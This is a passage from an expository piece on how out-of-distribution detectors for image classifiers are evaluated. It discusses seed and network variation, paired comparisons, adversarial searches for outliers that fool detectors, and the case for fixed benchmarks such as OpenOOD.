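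A worst-case figure should appear with the name of the dataset it came from, because someone who sorts bird photographs can ignore a failure on infographics. The figure also depends on how many datasets the test includes. Adding a dataset can worsen the worst result but never improve it, so the worst result across 16 datasets is not comparable with the worst across five.

A ranking needs to be tested on several networks as well as several datasets. The networks should cover several training recipes and, where possible, several seeds per recipe. A confidence interval computed by resampling test images doesn't measure variation between seeds, which could move a detector from first place to last.

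Evaluators should run all detectors on the same networks so that they can compare them network by network. In Szyc and colleagues' test of ten ResNets, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy averaged 87.77% and the maximum logit 87.74%, each with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If the two had run on separate sets of ten networks, the standard error of the gap would be 0.19 points, and a gap of 0.03 would look like chance. But energy ranked above the maximum logit on all ten networks. If two detectors were equally good, one of them would win on all ten only about once in 500 times. Readers need both the size of the gap and its confidence interval to see that the difference is real but far too small to matter.

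Researchers cannot pair results by network when they compare training methods, because each method produces a different network. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained five ResNet-18s with each of four training objectives and compared the averages using a test that allows for unequal variances. Cross-entropy, the standard objective, gave the most consistent AUROCs.

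Szyc and colleagues recommend several training runs and confidence intervals, but they concede that retraining large networks takes a lot of compute, which is the main obstacle to these tests. Testing post-hoc detectors on networks that others have already trained takes much less. Those networks cover different training recipes, but seldom different random seeds of one recipe.

### Searching for the outliers a detector misses

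A fixed OOD set can also become so easy that detectors score too similarly to be ranked. Six published detectors had AUROCs above 99% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, as the OOD set. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) separated them by searching for new house-number images that each detector would wrongly classify as ID.

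The search uses a generator $g$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One generator rotates, moves, stretches or resizes an existing photograph, and another changes its colours. A third is StyleGAN2, a network that produces new images resembling its training set. If $s$ is the detector's anomaly score, the search visits values of $z$ with probability:

$$p(z) \propto e^{-s(g(z))/T}$$

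Images with low anomaly scores are therefore the most likely, but the search can still move through worse ones to reach a better region. It needs only the detector's scores, and it keeps the lowest-scoring image from each run. With 5,000 runs, these were the AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | SVHN test images | Worst rotations and shifts | Worst colour changes | Worst generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
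| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 76.1 | 89.2 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

(CSI is the detector that Tack and colleagues introduced, and SNGP is a classifier modified to take account of distances between inputs.)

The four detectors' scores range over half a point on the ordinary test and more than 70 points on the generated images. The search also shows what kinds of images cause failures, such as the pink and cyan images that the Mahalanobis detector accepted with high confidence.

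These AUROCs describe the worst images the search found. They do not measure how often a camera would produce such an image, and a longer search could lower them further. The ranking also depends on the starting dataset. On generated faces, CSI fell to 48.4%, behind outlier exposure at 73.6%.

Each detector needs its own search, because detectors with very different designs, such as CSI and outlier exposure, detected each other's worst outliers. At 2,000 steps per run, one search involves scoring ten million images. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues report, this scoring takes about half an hour for a detector based on MSP and about three days for CSI, excluding the time to generate the images.

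### The case for keeping a fixed benchmark

When rankings depend on so many choices, letting everyone choose their own test data makes flattering results easy to find. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ran seven general anomaly-detection algorithms on 690 datasets, varying the datasets, settings, seeds and measures. Five of the seven each came first in more than 10% of the test set-ups. For any competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random set-ups was enough to find one where it came first.

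A shared benchmark removes that freedom. It also lets readers compare a new result with an old one without rerunning both, and makes errors easier to find because many people use the same files. Genç and colleagues could choose their scoring rules on OpenOOD's validation images and keep the test images for the end only because the split was already fixed.

A widely used dataset may still be a poor choice. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted the datasets in 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of the papers. They attribute such dataset choices partly to convenience. When they built a test from scene photographs and sorted the OOD classes by similarity in meaning, the ranking of detectors changed.

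More datasets would help somewhat, but Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200, which is out of reach for ImageNet, where OpenOOD has five OOD test sets. Unlike Szyc and colleagues, they found that random seeds hardly mattered, probably because the algorithms they tested work directly on the data and not on the features of a retrained network. For image classifiers, adding networks to a fixed set of images is more practical. Old and new results stay comparable on the original network, and the added networks show whether a new detector's lead depends on that network.
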